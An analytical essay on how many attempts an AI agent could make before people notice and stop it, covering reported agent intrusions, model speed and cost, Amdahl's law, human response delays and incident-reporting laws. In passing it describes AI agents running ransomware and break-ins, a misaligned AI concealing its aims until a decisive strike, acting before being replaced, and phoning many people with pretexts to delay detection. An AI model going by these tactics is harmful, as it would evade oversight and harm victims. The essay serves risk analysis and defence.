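# AI Speed, Human Reaction Time and the Number of Attempts an AI Could Make Before Being Stopped

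## The argument that speed buys extra attempts

AI systems can act on computers much faster than people can, and people need time to notice a problem, understand it and stop it. During that time, an AI system with a harmful aim might fail and try again repeatedly. Writers on AI risk have discussed the speed of machine thought for years, mostly by comparing it with the speed of the brain. In practice, it matters more how many complete attempts an AI system could make in the time people take to respond, and how many of those attempts would be useful, which the comparison with the brain leaves out.

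In 2026 the security company Sysdig caught an AI agent retrying at this sort of pace. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using software tools over many steps. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how this one carried out a ransomware attack (ransomware encrypts a victim's data and demands payment) from start to finish. During the attack, the agent created an administrator's account for itself on a server and tried to log in, but the login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once. Nineteen seconds after that it deleted the faulty account and built a new one by a different method, and eleven seconds later it logged in. The whole episode, from the first account to the successful login, took 54 seconds. Clark emphasises the quality of the second try, which he calls "not a generic retry, but an accurate diagnosis".

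An attempt is one complete try at a goal, from planning it to learning whether it worked. A retry is another attempt at the same goal after an earlier one has failed. Attempt time is how long one attempt takes, including thinking, acting and waiting for results. The agent's first attempt at the login took 12 seconds, plus any planning before the first logged command. The response window is the time from the first noticeable act until someone stops the activity. A person could hardly open an alert and read it in 54 seconds.

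Effective retries are attempts that come before the response and have a real chance of working because they differ from the earlier failures or learn from them. By Clark's reconstruction, the faulty account probably held an empty password record. If so, the same login would have failed every time. The retry worked because the agent had removed the cause of the failure. Serial speed is how fast one AI system completes steps that must follow one another, and parallel attempts are those that several copies or agents make at the same time.

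### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fast machine mind its usual name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A "speed superintelligence" can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To the slower of these two minds a dropped teacup would seem to sink towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (Several hours is generous. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall one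 metre, which comes to about 75 minutes at that speed.)

While the cup falls, the fast mind only thinks and sends messages. The replacement still travels at the speed of the post, and if it takes two days to arrive, the mind experiences the wait as about 55 years.

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together. This is close to the difference between serial speed and parallel attempts. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one of them would. Speed has an even larger advantage for retries, because attempts that start together can't be adjusted in light of one another's failures.

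In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends showing people a slow-motion film of a crowd that looks almost like a still photograph, and asking them to imagine AI systems that see humanity that way. He had noticed that people who ask how AI might go wrong want a single story, and that once they hear one, they think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. The film illustrates the speed gap without a story. Critch then asks his listener to picture a year in which AI systems decide and act 10 million times faster than humans. For the AI systems, that year would amount to 10 million years among people who might as well be plants.

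The figure of 10 million compares the speed of transistors with that of brain cells. One reader reconstructed it by dividing a processor's billion cycles per second by a neuron's hundred or so firings. Other readers objected that no complete AI system would run that much faster than a brain, though one thought 100 times was plausible and enough for the argument. Another calculated from the camera's frame rate that the film itself probably slows life down about 26 times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses the same comparison more carefully, only to show how quickly human-style thinking could in principle happen. It does not predict how much computing a simulation of a real neuron would need. A ratio of speeds cannot give the number of attempts, which also depends on what the AI is trying to do and how long each try takes.

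Talk of "tries" entered the subject as a claim about humans rather than AIs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In his view, a misaligned system above some level of intelligence kills everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he writes, human science would solve alignment. A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe, which stays far out of reach and can have many kinds of error that a software update cannot fix.

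In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that the phrase "first critical try" covers too much when used loosely. A sip of bottled water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the bottle holds no poison, but nobody worries about it because the assumption is so likely to be true. The phrase also doesn't imply that people learn nothing from failure. They can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching AI systems in an attempted takeover. People also sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that such practice may not carry over to AI, which is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

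Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first time some AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. He also considers groups of AI agents that hold this advantage together, whether they coordinate or simply happen to seek power at around the same time. Timing matters a good deal when they don't coordinate. If a second agent escapes its developers' control six months after the first, people may have already dealt with the first, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days.

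The argument from speed concerns how many tries the AI gets, whereas Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both count humanity's tries. The number of AI tries hardly matters on Carlsmith's main definition, since an AI with a decisive advantage succeeds when it tries and so needs only one attempt. But he adds in a footnote that real attempts succeed with some probability, and that the world may see a succession of AI systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Some of those systems would probably fail on a single try but might succeed, so it matters a great deal whether they get one try or fifty.

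### Four premises

The argument that speed buys extra attempts rests on four claims:

1. Attempts are short.
2. Responses are slow.
3. A failure does not end the series.
4. Later attempts are better than repetitions.

Board games satisfy all four conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky uses this example to show how little human learning speed constrains a machine. Each game was short, nobody was trying to stop the program, losing a game did no harm, and the program learned from its losses. Outside board games, each condition is open to dispute.

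There is good evidence that attempts are short when they take place entirely on computers. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI agent attacking a decoy server run by Amazon's cloud business took 94 actions, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. These actions made up one intrusion, so the attempt time is nearer 12.7 minutes than eight seconds. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) replays roughly 17,600 attacker actions from a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and these should not be read as separate attempts either. Counting actions can overstate the number of attempts by a factor of a hundred or more.

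General statements about how much faster AI "is" help even less. Bostrom's illustrations use speedups of 10,000 and a million times, and Critch uses 10 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country" of AI geniuses that can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but then says it takes only ten cognitive actions for each human one. These ratios range from ten to 10 million, a difference of six orders of magnitude, so timing an attempt is a better way to estimate how many an AI could make.

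Slow responses are easy to find. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) summarises an account that the security specialist David Kennedy gave on CNN of a company he was helping through a live breach. AI agents got in, copied a large amount of data and encrypted the file system within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, which is enough time for nineteen runs of that length. It noticed because the damage made systems throw errors and restart, so an attempt that failed early and broke nothing might have stayed hidden for longer.

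Organisations can respond quickly if they have prepared. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can step in at once because the company planned for theft months or years before, when it set up procedures and put an employee there. If the theft were of a kind the company had not foreseen, it would need time to work out a response. Legislatures are slower than companies. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act on AI, long enough for the technology to change beyond recognition.

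The claim that a failure does not end the series is the most open to objection. A failed attempt may trip an alarm, lead someone to lock the account or prompt the developer to shut the system down, any of which would close the response window early. The importance of this effect varies so much between goals that no general figure is possible.

The argument depends on later attempts being better than earlier ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 48 attempts give a 38% chance that at least one works, and 480 give more than 99%. Assuming independence is reasonable when failures come from bad luck, such as a wrong guess or a busy server. But many failures have a fixed cause, such as the faulty account in Clark's case, and 480 identical attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one. An AI system that cannot tell why it failed gains very little from its speed. One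 that can tell may need only two or three tries, and its speed then matters mainly because the second try comes hours sooner.

### The basic count

If attempts follow one another without a break, the number that fit is

attempts = response window ÷ attempt time,

rounded down to a whole number. Take a response window of 24 hours. An attempt that lasts 30 minutes fits 48 times, which means one first try and 47 retries. Cut the attempt time to 3 minutes and the figure rises to 480. An attempt that depends on a two-day delivery does not fit at all, and no thinking speed will make it fit, because the delivery takes two days whether the AI plans its order in an hour or in a millisecond. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a broader objection of this kind. As *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports it, he expects that faster thought would soon be waiting on slower processes.

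The number of attempts is the response time divided by the length of each attempt, so a defender can reduce it by responding faster or by making each attempt take longer. If attempts take 3 minutes, a team that cuts its response time from a day to an hour reduces the count from 480 to 20. When attempts took half an hour, a one-day response allowed 48, and holding 3-minute attempts to that number would require a response within 2 hours and 24 minutes. If attempts become ten times shorter, the response has to become ten times faster to keep the count the same. Any obstacle that adds an unavoidable wait to each attempt works as well as a quicker response, and may be cheaper.

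The formula also depends on when the response window opens. It opens with the first noticeable act, so the formula does not count attempts that nobody could have noticed. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software may fail there any number of times before the window opens.

Running copies of an agent in parallel can allow many attempts before even a fast response. Forty-eight agents that start together and take 30 minutes each will finish 48 attempts in half an hour, while a single agent would need a full day. But parallel agents can't learn from one another's attempts unless they share results as they go, which some already do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, covers a large group of OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate. It reports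 that some of them joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk in order to produce information for the rest.

### Goals that allow a second try

Whether an AI can retry depends mostly on what a failed attempt changes. A rejected password leaves the server as it was, and such rejections are routine. Persuasion allows retries as long as there is someone else to ask. One reader of Critch's essay asked for an example of something that a fast AI could do and people could not, and another suggested telephoning thousands of people at once. The AI would hang up on anyone who was unimpressed and call someone else, giving each person a different pretext to delay detection. This works only where the people are interchangeable. An AI that needs somebody at a company to share a file can try many employees, but if it has to persuade the head of security, it may get only one attempt, because a clumsy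 first approach would put her on guard.

For other goals, a single visible failure rules out further attempts. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of destroying the chips that train and run AI models: "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people will notice. He is describing an AI that carries out its makers' wishes to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, but a hostile AI would face the same problem. If it openly tries to seize power and fails, people learn what it wants and are unlikely to leave it running. Yudkowsky therefore expects a capable misaligned AI to hide its aims until it is nearly certain to win with its first overt strike. Since such an AI would make no visible attempts before that strike, its speed would give it more time to prepare rather than more tries.

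The AI may not be able to wait, though. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that developers retrain and replace their models, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, so an AI that waits for good odds may lose the chance to try. It might therefore act while the odds were still poor. The essay adds that the weakest AI capable of a takeover could still have many of the flaws of present language models. People have the best chance of surviving and learning from early, clumsy attempts by such systems.

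Large goals also contain smaller ones. In Yudkowsky's illustrative scenario, an AI emails orders to laboratory suppliers and bribes or persuades a stranger to do the bench work before any open strike. If the first stranger refuses, the AI can ask another within seconds. Each order takes days to arrive, so the AI can repeat that step only a few times in a month. A count of 480 attempts might be correct for the strangers and mean very little for the whole plan, whose odds depend far more on the strike, which the AI cannot repeat.

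## How fast AI systems act in sequence

An AI agent spends each attempt either writing text or waiting for other software to respond. Faster chips shorten only the writing time, so an agent that writes 14 times as fast may finish only four to seven times as fast.

### Why a language model writes one token at a time

A language model writes by predicting one token (about three quarters of an English word), adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't work on the end of an answer while it is still writing the beginning. An agent can read a long log file much faster than it could write one, because all the tokens of a prompt already exist and the model can process them together.

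For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make it up) out of memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how long that takes. In his simplest case, one chip handles short requests:

time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (arithmetic for all requests ÷ arithmetic speed)

NVIDIA's H100 chip reads at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. It must read them all for each token, which limits the model to 47 tokens a second per request. The arithmetic for one request takes well under a millisecond, so the chip can serve about 300 requests during the same pass through the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Up to that point, adding users doesn't slow anyone down,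 and the cost of running the chip is split among more people.

A provider can speed up a model by splitting its weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, typically four times in each layer of the model. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges for every token. On H100s, each exchange takes at least about 7 microseconds, plus about 4 to start the next calculation. This adds up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the model to about 290 tokens a second even if reading memory took no time. Exchanges also take longer with more chips, so beyond some number, adding another chip makes the model slower.

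Speculative decoding reduces the delay from generating tokens one at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token when the large model accepts 80% of the guesses. He calculates that five well-known models running on H100s have top speeds of between 106 and 215 tokens a second with speculative decoding.

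Cerebras (2026), a company that makes chips for running AI models, attributes most of the delay to memory. Its own chip is an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores and a total memory speed of 21 quadrillion bytes a second, more than 6,000 times the H100's. Yet OpenAI advertises a speed gain of at most 14 times for its model on this hardware. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's standard service may use newer chips than the H100 and doesn't aim for top speed, but it fits Erdil's finding that delays between chips matter more than memory speed when prompts are short. He estimates that doubling memory speed alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less. Memory speed matters more with long prompts, because most models must also reread stored data about all the earlier text for each new token. This affects agents, which tend to build up long histories.

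### What faster output costs

Providers keep tokens cheap by batching many users' requests together. Each additional request adds to the data that the chips exchange, which slows output, so a provider that wants fast output has to run smaller batches on more chips.

Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, show how sharply cost can rise with speed. A sensible setup gives each user 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million tokens, with 247 requests sharing the chips. The maximum of 215 tokens a second assumes that a single request has 14 chips to itself. At his rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that works out at about $36 per million tokens, 33 times the cost for less than twice the speed.

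Commercial fast modes stop well short of that extreme. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models, a million output tokens cost $40 at the standard rate, and the Ultrafast price is $120 at first and $240 after February.

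Many customers will pay more for faster output. Erdil found that the speeds providers chose made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed, which would make a token at double speed worth eight times as much. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2.5 times as fast as the standard service at six times the price. By May the fast mode had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, compared with about 40 for the standard service. Under the cube rule, that 1.75-fold speedup is worth about 5.4 times the standard price, a little less than Anthropic charged, and SemiAnalysis complained that the deal was getting worse.

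### Speeds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers had access. Dividing 750 by 14 gives a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also measured 54 tokens a second in September for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

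GPT-6 Astra got its own Ultrafast mode on October 1. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives its speed as up to eight times standard, which would be about 430 tokens a second. That is slower than the August preview, but the mode runs on NVIDIA's general-purpose Blackwell chips, and OpenAI opened it to developers generally. GPT-6 Astra also has a middle tier, Fast mode, at twice the standard price. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to AI providers, recorded a median of 84 tokens a second for Fast mode on live traffic.

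Other models have run faster, mostly because they are smaller. In May, VentureBeat reported that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. The programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, lists over 1,200 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of an OpenAI coding model, and 17,000 for a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, which the startup Taalas built into a custom chip. When he asked Codex-Spark to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it finished far sooner than the full model, but the drawing was much worse.

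Willison also tried Google's Gemini Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from a text full of blanks and fills in many of them at each pass, rather than writing in order. Gemini Diffusion reached 857 tokens a second in 2025, though Google compared its quality only to that of one of its cheapest models.

### Comparisons with human thought

English speakers talk at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and read silently at about 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. A model writing 54 tokens a second is about 16 times as fast as speech. At 750 tokens a second, it is about 225 times as fast as speech and 140 times as fast as reading.

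*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. A good typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each character carries about one bit because English text is largely predictable. If a token has four characters, then by the same calculation a model produces about 220 bits a second at 54 tokens a second and 3,000 at 750.

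Those ratios, 22 and 300, are easy to over-interpret. Ten bits a second measures people's output and leaves out most of what the brain does. Zheng and Meister put the input from the senses at around a billion bits a second. Also, not every token a model writes conveys as much as a human word. Reasoning models write long monologues before they answer, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, considers these monologues highly wasteful. An experienced engineer may recognise a fault at a glance and say nothing, while a model writes 2,000 tokens to reach the same diagnosis.

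Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes an average of 3.1 minutes per benchmark task at its lowest effort setting and 19.2 minutes at its highest. The model generates tokens at nearly the same speed at both settings, but it uses about five times as many at the highest. It also scores 57 on Artificial Analysis' index at the highest setting, against 43 at the lowest. An agent with limited time could make about six attempts at the lowest setting or one at the highest, and for a hard goal the single attempt may well be the better choice.

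Newer models can also save time by taking fewer unnecessary steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's simulations of computer use (operating a screen as a person would), GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that the November models get better results with fewer output tokens.

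### Thinking, calling a tool and waiting

An agent works in a cycle. It reads its task, reasons about what to do, and writes a request to a tool, such as a command for a server or a web search. It then waits for the result, reads it, and decides on the next step. Faster generation shortens the reasoning and writing in each cycle, but not the wait for the tool.

Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole task. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the underlying argument in 1967 about dividing work among processors. Suppose a task takes time T, and token generation makes up a share p of it. If generation becomes s times faster, it takes pT ÷ s, while everything else still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

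gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

However large s becomes, the gain stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p).

If an attempt has 40 steps, each with 2,000 tokens of output and 10 seconds of tool time, writing the 80,000 tokens takes about 25 minutes at 54 tokens a second. The tools add 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so the attempt lasts about 31 minutes. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes under 2 minutes, but the tools take as long as before, so the attempt lasts about 8.4 minutes. Writing 14 times faster therefore makes the whole attempt only 3.7 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the attempt would be only 4.7 times faster.

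Measured gains are somewhat larger than in this example. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in both modes on professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, and the fast mode finished 5.6 times faster. It was 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge where most of the work is reasoning. If the tokens came 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that generating them took up about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. These are the chip maker's own tests, and tasks with slower tools would gain less.

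The price of the extra speed would deter few people running a single agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, the 80,000 output tokens cost $3.20 in standard mode and $19.20 in Ultrafast mode from March 2027, with input tokens charged on top in both cases.

Added delays slow a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If servers made every request wait another 10 seconds, the slow agent's attempt would grow from 31 minutes to 38, an increase of about a fifth, while the fast agent's would grow from 8.4 minutes to 15, almost four fifths. A defender who could do little about a model's token speed could still offset much of its benefit by adding delays. Shorter delays likewise help the fast agent more. If each tool answered in one second, it would finish in under two and a half minutes.

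### What more copies can and cannot shorten

The same chips can serve one fast stream of text or many slow ones. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by the NVIDIA researcher Sankaralingam, projects that 128 chips running DeepSeek-V3 could generate 2,400 tokens a second for one user, or 42 tokens a second for each of about 2,700 users, which is 114,000 in total. The slower arrangement produces 47 times as much text, so an AI developer with a fixed supply of chips has to choose between speed and total output.

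Running more copies is the better use of the chips when the work divides into independent pieces, such as searching a thousand files for a password. It doesn't help when each step needs the result of the previous one. For example, the ransomware agent's second login depended on what it had learned from the first.

Amdahl's law also applies to running many copies of an AI system, with s as the number of copies and p as the share of the work they can divide. If half of a 30-minute attempt consists of steps that must be done one after another, a million copies still need at least 15 minutes.

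Copies can partly get around the chain by guessing. Gwern suggests that a system waiting for a user's answer could plan ahead for each of the most plausible answers. An agent waiting for a slow tool could likewise prepare a plan for each plausible result. This would save thinking time but wouldn't shorten the wait for the tool.

### How much faster agents could become

Gwern argues that models are still far from the physical limits on speed. He cites a demonstration in which a Cerebras system wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second, and would not be surprised if the same job eventually took about 10 milliseconds. Part of the speedup would come from shortening the reasoning and using a programming language that packs more into each token. The rest would come from stripping down the model and building specialized chips, perhaps with the weights fixed in the circuitry. Taalas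 has since built something close to such a chip for a small model. Gwern doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds, but his main point is that a machine with human ability need not be limited to human speed.

Sankaralingam is more specific about what is within reach. He expects established technology to manage 5,000 tokens a second per user, while 50,000 or 100,000 would need new algorithms and new hardware, with delays between chips as a main obstacle. The 40-step attempt shows how much those speeds would add if the tools stayed as they are:

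| Tokens a second | Writing | Waiting for tools | Whole attempt | Attempts in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 24.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 31.4 minutes | 45 |
| 750 | 1.8 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 170 |
| 5,000 | 16 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 207 |
| 100,000 | under 1 second | 6.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 215 |

Increasing a model's speed from 54 to 750 tokens a second nearly quadruples the number of attempts, but increasing it from 750 to 100,000 adds only about a quarter more. Very large counts require fast tools as well as fast models. An agent that generated 100,000 tokens a second and used tools that responded in a tenth of a second could make about 18,000 attempts in a day. That many attempts might be realistic for an attack on a private copy of some software, but hardly for anything that involves a person or a delivery.

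Erdil's work also gives reasons to doubt that the largest models will get there soon. His rule of thumb is that an ordinary model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. He also found that each new generation of NVIDIA chips raised speed at a given cost per token by only about 25%. The jump to 750 tokens a second shows that a different kind of hardware can exceed that trend, though each new design may give only one such jump.

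Published forecasts mostly assume modest multiples of human speed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI programmers working at 30 times human speed in early 2027 and their successors thinking at about 50 times human speed later that year. If human speed is taken as the rate of speech, those multiples correspond to only 100 to 170 tokens a second, which the fastest services already exceed. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) assumes 10 to 100 times human speed but adds that slow software or the physical world may hold the AI back. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a fast AI programmer likewise speed up the company's overall algorithmic progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

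## How long people and institutions take to notice and respond

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, while the typical victim of a serious computer break-in needs two weeks to find out about it. The response window contains four delays:

1. Detection: a sign of the activity reaches a person or a monitoring system.
2. Interpretation: someone works out what the sign means.
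3. Decision: someone with the authority to act chooses what to do.
4. Execution: people carry out the decision, and the activity stops.

The military theorist John Boyd divided decisions into similar stages, which he called observe, orient, decide and act.

### Why removing one delay may change little

If each step has to wait for the one before it, the delays add:

response window = detection + interpretation + decision + execution.

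Suppose an AI agent starts trying to copy files from a company's server at night. An alarm goes off after 20 minutes. The engineer on call takes two hours to confirm that the traffic isn't a scheduled backup. She has no authority to disconnect the server, which also handles customers' orders, and it takes her three hours to reach an executive who can approve it. Disconnecting it takes ten minutes. The agent has had five and a half hours, long enough for 110 attempts of three minutes each.

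If the company buys a monitoring system that raises the alarm instantly, the agent still gets 103 attempts. If it lets the engineer disconnect the server on her own authority, the agent gets 50. The new rule costs almost nothing to introduce, though sooner or later an engineer will take a healthy server offline. Amdahl's law applies to the response just as it does to a fast agent that uses slow tools.

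Some of the delays can overlap. If the engineer starts calling the executive as soon as the alarm sounds, she can investigate while waiting for an answer. This shortens the window to three and a half hours, or 70 attempts.

### Individuals and on-call teams

The quarter-second reaction time is for someone who expects the light and has only one button to press. People can react this fast only because they were told beforehand that the light means "press", so they don't have to interpret it or decide what to do. They take longer when there are several possible signals and responses. Even in a quarter of a second, a model writing 750 tokens a second produces about 190 tokens.

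People supervising a machine need seconds to take over from it. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

Trained professionals also need time to understand an emergency. After US Airways Flight 1549 hit geese and lost thrust in both engines in 2009, investigators had pilots fly the same situation in a simulator. Some pilots who turned back immediately reached an airport. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed.

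Someone supervising an AI agent may have far more to take in than a driver or a pilot. The 31-minute attempt in the earlier example produced 80,000 tokens of text, which would take a supervisor more than four hours to read at normal speed.

Engineers on call may be asleep or away from their desks. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives typical targets for starting work on a problem of 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Fixing the problem takes additional time. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a faulty update that was crashing millions of Windows computers. It took that long even though the damage was obvious and worldwide, and the engineers only had to withdraw their own file. An agent that needed three minutes per attempt could have made 26 attempts in that time. Computers that had already crashed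 often needed repair by hand, which went on for days.

Most alarms are much less obvious than that, and false alarms slow down the people who have to interpret them. Suppose a company's systems record 100,000 events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events will raise about 1,010 alerts, so only about one in a hundred is real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 21 people a full working day. A company with five analysts must either leave most alerts unread or make the detector less sensitive, which means finding some attacks later.

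An office with a 40-hour working week is closed 76% of the time. From five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday, it is closed for 64 hours, long enough for an AI to make 1,280 three-minute attempts. Companies can pay for night shifts, but the people on them are usually junior and may not have the authority to shut down anything important.

Company leaders have that authority, but they tend to use it slowly. They need a briefing, they consult lawyers, and they know that shutting down a product will cost money and anger customers. They may also disagree that there is a problem. In June 2026, users lost access to two Anthropic models nine hours after the US government demanded that the company withdraw them. The following month, OpenAI's leaders had to respond to an attack by the company's own agents.

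### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on detection come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. They measure dwell time, which SecurityWeek defines as the number of days an attacker is present before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024 but still far below the 146 days of 2015. Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who work as IT staff inside foreign companies. Both kinds of intruder try to stay as long as possible, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days.

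*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws these numbers from Mandiant's own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. The sample therefore leaves out intrusions that victims handled themselves, many of which were probably short, and intrusions that nobody has found yet, some of which will turn out to be very long. These omissions bias the figure in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether 14 days is too high or too low for intrusions in general.

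Victims often learn of a break-in from someone else. They found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, while outsiders told them in 34% and the attackers in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time, because they need to ask for money. According to a longform.social summary of the report, the median time to discovery was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them.

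Late detection also makes it harder to work out what happened. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days, but companies commonly keep their logs for only 90. By the time they discover the intruder, they have lost the record of how the intruder got in. Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor alerts as urgent, because routine-looking malware often leads to a more serious attack. That makes sense, but it gives analysts more to check unless they can also reduce false alarms.

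Dividing a dwell time of 14 days by three minutes gives 6,720, but this is not a sound estimate of how many attempts an AI agent would get, because dwell time is different from the response window. Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, which may be some time before the first noticeable act, and stops at detection, when people still have to interpret, decide and act. Intruders who last two weeks also tend to do so by being quiet, and someone would probably notice an agent that failed thousands of times sooner. The company that David Kennedy was helping noticed its destructive AI intruders within hours.

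### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Regulators usually learn about an incident only when a company reports it. California and New York have passed laws that set deadlines for these reports, and in July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
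| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | When the company learns that its model was involved |

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. What triggers the deadline may matter as much as its length. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, while in New York a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough. A New York developer therefore can't wait to report until it has worked out what happened.

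None of these deadlines requires a company to stop the incident. A developer could file a complete report on the fifteenth day, after 7,200 three-minute attempts, and leave the model running. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of a report to California's Office of Emergency Services are unclear. Other companies can't easily learn from the reports either, because they are closed to public records requests, though the office will publish summaries from 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). The EU's AI Act separately lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusing.

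A series of failed attempts might not have to be reported. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists loss of control among the incidents that SB 53 covers, but the law counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly tried to break into a server 50 times and failed, hurting nobody, might fit neither description.

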